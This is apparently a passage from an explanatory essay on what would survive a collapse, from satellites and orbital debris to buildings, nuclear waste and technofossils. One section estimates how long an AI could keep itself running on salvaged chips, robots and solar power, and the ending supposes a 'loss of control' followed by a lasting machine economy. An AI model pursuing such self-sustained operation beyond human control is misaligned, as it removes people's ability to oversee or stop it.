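Electronics may last longest in orbit, where there is no damp and the sun supplies power. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, an amateur radio satellite launched in 1974, stopped transmitting in 1981 when its batteries short-circuited. It started again in 2002, apparently because the short circuit had broken open and the solar panels could power the radio directly. It has worked in sunlight for much of the time since, without repairs. A few satellites like this could plausibly still be transmitting a century after a collapse, but radiation gradually damages electronics in space,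 and no satellite has yet worked that long.

### How long machines could live on salvage

Salvage might keep some computers running after the factories stopped. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, of which 1% run at a time while the rest wait in storage. If 9% of the running chips fail each year, a middling figure for today's data centres, then:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 9,000 spares used each year

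9,900,000 ÷ 9,000 = 1,100 years

The result is the same for any number of chips, because doubling the stock also doubles the number running. If only a few chips run at a time, the same calculation gives absurdly long lifetimes. A group of 16 chips would use about 1.4 spares a year, so 10 million spares would last nearly 7 million years.

What the calculation leaves out is ageing in storage. If a fraction s of the spares becomes unusable each year, they run out after:

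t = ln(1 + 1,100 × s) ÷ s

| Spares lost in storage each year | Spares run out after |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,100 years |
| 0.1% | 740 years |
| 1% | 250 years |
| 3% | 120 years |
| 10% | 47 years |

Running fewer chips doesn't help much once most losses happen in storage. With storage losses of 3% a year, running a tenth as many would extend operation from 120 years to only about 190.

Nobody has measured these losses over decades for modern AI chips. In Microsoft's underwater experiment, servers running in dry nitrogen failed at about 0.3% a year. If the same rate applied to stored chips, the spares would last almost 500 years, but a two-year experiment can't show what happens to solder and seals over centuries. Parts of the same age also tend to wear out around the same time, so the losses would probably accelerate.

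The spares would be scattered around the world too. Servers holding 9.9 million chips, at eight chips and 130 kilograms per server, would weigh about 160,000 tonnes, or 8,000 truckloads of 20 tonnes. Collecting them in ten years would take just over two loads a day, and robots couldn't reach other continents by truck. They would have to work quickly, because by the end of that decade roads in wet climates would be breaking up and many spares would already be damp.

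The machines would also need reliable power. If 16,000 chips need about 100 megawatts of solar panels, 100,000 chips would need about 625 megawatts. Most of the panels that engineers installed on a roof in Lugano, Switzerland, in 1982 still worked after 35 years. Batteries age much faster, even when unused, so an AI might have to stop running at night.

Robots are probably the weakest part of the salvage case. Replacing 9,000 chips a year means only about 25 a day, but the robots would also have to clean panels, patch roofs, repair cooling pumps and fix one another. Their batteries would fail within a couple of decades, although robots indoors could run from cables. Their gears would wear out, and their rubber and grease would deteriorate. There are also far fewer robots to strip for parts than there are chips. Today's humanoid robots can't do most of this work reliably, so the salvage case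 assumes better ones.

With good robots and dry storage, an AI could plausibly keep running on salvaged parts for several decades. Lasting a century or two would take unusually good preparation. To last 1,100 years, the AI would have to make at least some of its own parts.

### Satellites that nobody steers

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, made 148,696 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculated how soon a collision might happen if all such manoeuvres stopped, a measure they call the CRASH Clock.

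The method treats satellites like molecules in a gas:

possible collisions per second = ½ × n² × A × v × V

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the target area they present to each other, v is their relative speed and V is the volume of space. For Starlink's busiest layer in June 2025, about 550 kilometres up:

½ × (2 × 10⁻⁷)² × 0.0003 × 10 × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per second

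That is one every 11 days in this layer alone. Adding the rest of low Earth orbit, including debris and old rockets, shortened the interval to 5.5 days, compared with 164 days at the start of 2018. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page lists 3.0 days for March 2026, and Thiele and colleagues give 2.5 days for 4 May. At that rate, there is a 94% chance of at least one possible collision within a week.

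The calculation counts a possible collision whenever two satellites pass within ten metres of each other, and many such pairs would miss. With stricter distances, the 2025 figure rises from 5.5 days to 23. The clock also assumes that satellites lose control of their orientation immediately, but some would probably stay stable for weeks or months after losing contact with the ground. The first collision after a collapse would therefore probably come within weeks, but could come within hours. In one simulation, a satellite and a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of each other in the first three hours.

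Lawler (2026), in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, compares the energy of a puck-sized fragment hitting a satellite to two kilograms of TNT. She adds that the layer at 550 kilometres is dense enough for a runaway, in which debris from each collision causes more collisions. But a runaway takes decades or centuries to develop, and objects there fall to Earth much sooner:

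| Height | What is there | Time to fall without steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 480 km | Starlink's new orbit | A few months |
| 550 km | Starlink's old orbit | More than four years |
| 800 km | Much of the debris from past collisions | Often centuries |
| Above 1,000 km | Old satellites and rockets | 1,000 years or more |
| 5,900 km | LAGEOS, a science satellite | About 8.4 million years |
| 36,000 km | Television and weather satellites | Indefinitely |

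The Starlink times are for the quiet part of the solar cycle, when the upper atmosphere is thinner. They come from a SpaceX executive quoted in *SpaceX lowering orbits of 4,400 Starlink satellites for safety's sake* (2026). The company is lowering those satellites during 2026, partly so that dead ones fall faster. The figures for 800 and 1,000 kilometres come from NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

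According to Jonathan's Space Pages, 85% of active satellites are in the lower part of low Earth orbit, and most of these would fall within several years. If the 15,187 objects it counts there came down over five years, about 3,000 would fall each year, compared with the 1,200 intact objects that ESA recorded falling in 2025. Most would burn up, but some fragments would reach the ground.

Higher up, debris would keep increasing. In 100 ESA simulations of the next 200 years with no further launches, collisions between existing objects still produced fragments faster than the atmosphere removed them. Sixty-eight objects connected with nuclear power sources remain in Earth orbit, many from Soviet satellites that carried small reactors. Some will come down after centuries, when most of the shorter-lived radioactive material has decayed.

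According to the University of Maryland lecture, no Earth satellites will survive for a billion years, because low ones will fall and high ones will collide and break up. Fragments would survive, though. *DebrisWatch I* (2020) explains that geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, is too high for air drag to clear anything away. *A Temporal Map in Geostationary Orbit* (2012) describes one satellite, EchoStar XVI, whose builders attached a silicon disc of photographs for whoever might find it and expect the satellite to stay up until the dying sun expands, billions of years from now.

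### Ten thousand years

By this time almost every ordinary building would have fallen, and most exposed steel would have rusted away. According to Popular Science, stone buildings would probably stand longest, and the Egyptian pyramids have already lasted about 4,500 years in a dry climate. Glaciers could scrape northern cities off the ground in another ice age, though the carbon dioxide people have added to the air may delay the next one well beyond this date.

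No computer would work, even if its shape survived. Silicon is very stable, but the copper wires inside a modern chip are thousands of times thinner than a human hair, and slight corrosion can break them. Burial in airless mud would offer the best protection. At Vindolanda, a Roman fort in northern England, such mud has kept thin wooden letters legible for 1,900 years. A circuit board in the same mud might keep its visible layout for ten thousand years, but nobody has tested this.

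After about 10,000 years, some of the nuclear waste would still be dangerous. Plutonium-239, which reactors produce, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so roughly three quarters of it would remain.

One machine that could still be running is a mechanical clock that the Long Now Foundation, an American nonprofit, designed for a mountain in Texas. It is meant to keep time for 10,000 years using the temperature difference between day and night. Its slow movement, durable materials and dry location give it a better chance of lasting than a data centre.

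### What geologists could find after a million years

Zalasiewicz told Popular Science that surface signs of people would be gone or hard to recognise in less than a million years. Technofossils, which are manufactured objects or their imprints preserved in sediment or rock, would remain below the surface. Landfills are a good place for them to form because the waste is already buried and little oxygen gets in. According to the University of Maryland lecture, newspapers in landfills can be readable after decades.

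A chip might fossilise well, because its silicon sits in hard resin mixed with powdered glass, somewhat like an insect in amber. A geologist might find a thin rectangle, see regular patterns in it under a microscope, and conclude that somebody had made it. Working out what it computed would be much harder, since any stored data would have vanished long before.

In 2018 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed millions of years ago. They called this the Silurian hypothesis, after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They didn't think such a civilisation had existed, but they wanted to know what evidence ours would leave.

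Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and very little fossilises, so Schmidt and Frank expect the most widespread evidence to be chemical. Burning fossil fuels changes the proportions of carbon isotopes in sediment all over the world, and mining and farming add unusual amounts of metals and nitrogen. But a huge natural release of carbon about 56 million years ago, which warmed the planet by at least 5°C, left a similar signal in the rocks.

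Better evidence would come from things that nature rarely or never makes, such as plastics and some industrial chemicals. Plutonium-239 would be almost gone after a million years, but the much rarer plutonium-244 would have lost less than 1%. Exploding stars also scatter traces of plutonium-244, so geologists would have to find more than the natural amount.

In the deep sea, the layer left by 250 years of industry would be only about 2.5 millimetres thick, because mud builds up there at about a centimetre every thousand years. Burrowing animals would mix it with the mud above and below. River deltas collect sediment far faster and would preserve more detail.

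High orbits might hold clearer evidence. LAGEOS is a metal ball 60 centimetres across, covered in reflectors. Scientists bounce lasers off it to measure how the continents move. It has no electronics or moving parts, according to eoPortal's *LAGEOS (Laser Geodynamics Satellite-I) / LAGEOS-II*, so there is little in it to fail. It carries a plaque with maps of the continents in the past, at launch and 8.4 million years from now. NASA describes that last figure as very roughly the satellite's lifetime. A million years after a collapse, anyone with a suitable laser could probably still use it.

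The sediment could also show what had followed a loss of control. After a collapse, the remains of computers would appear in only a very thin layer of rock. A machine economy that lasted 100,000 years would leave chemical traces through about a metre of deep-sea mud. But Schmidt and Frank point out that a civilisation has to waste less to last, so a machine economy that recycled nearly everything might be harder to detect than the short human one before it.
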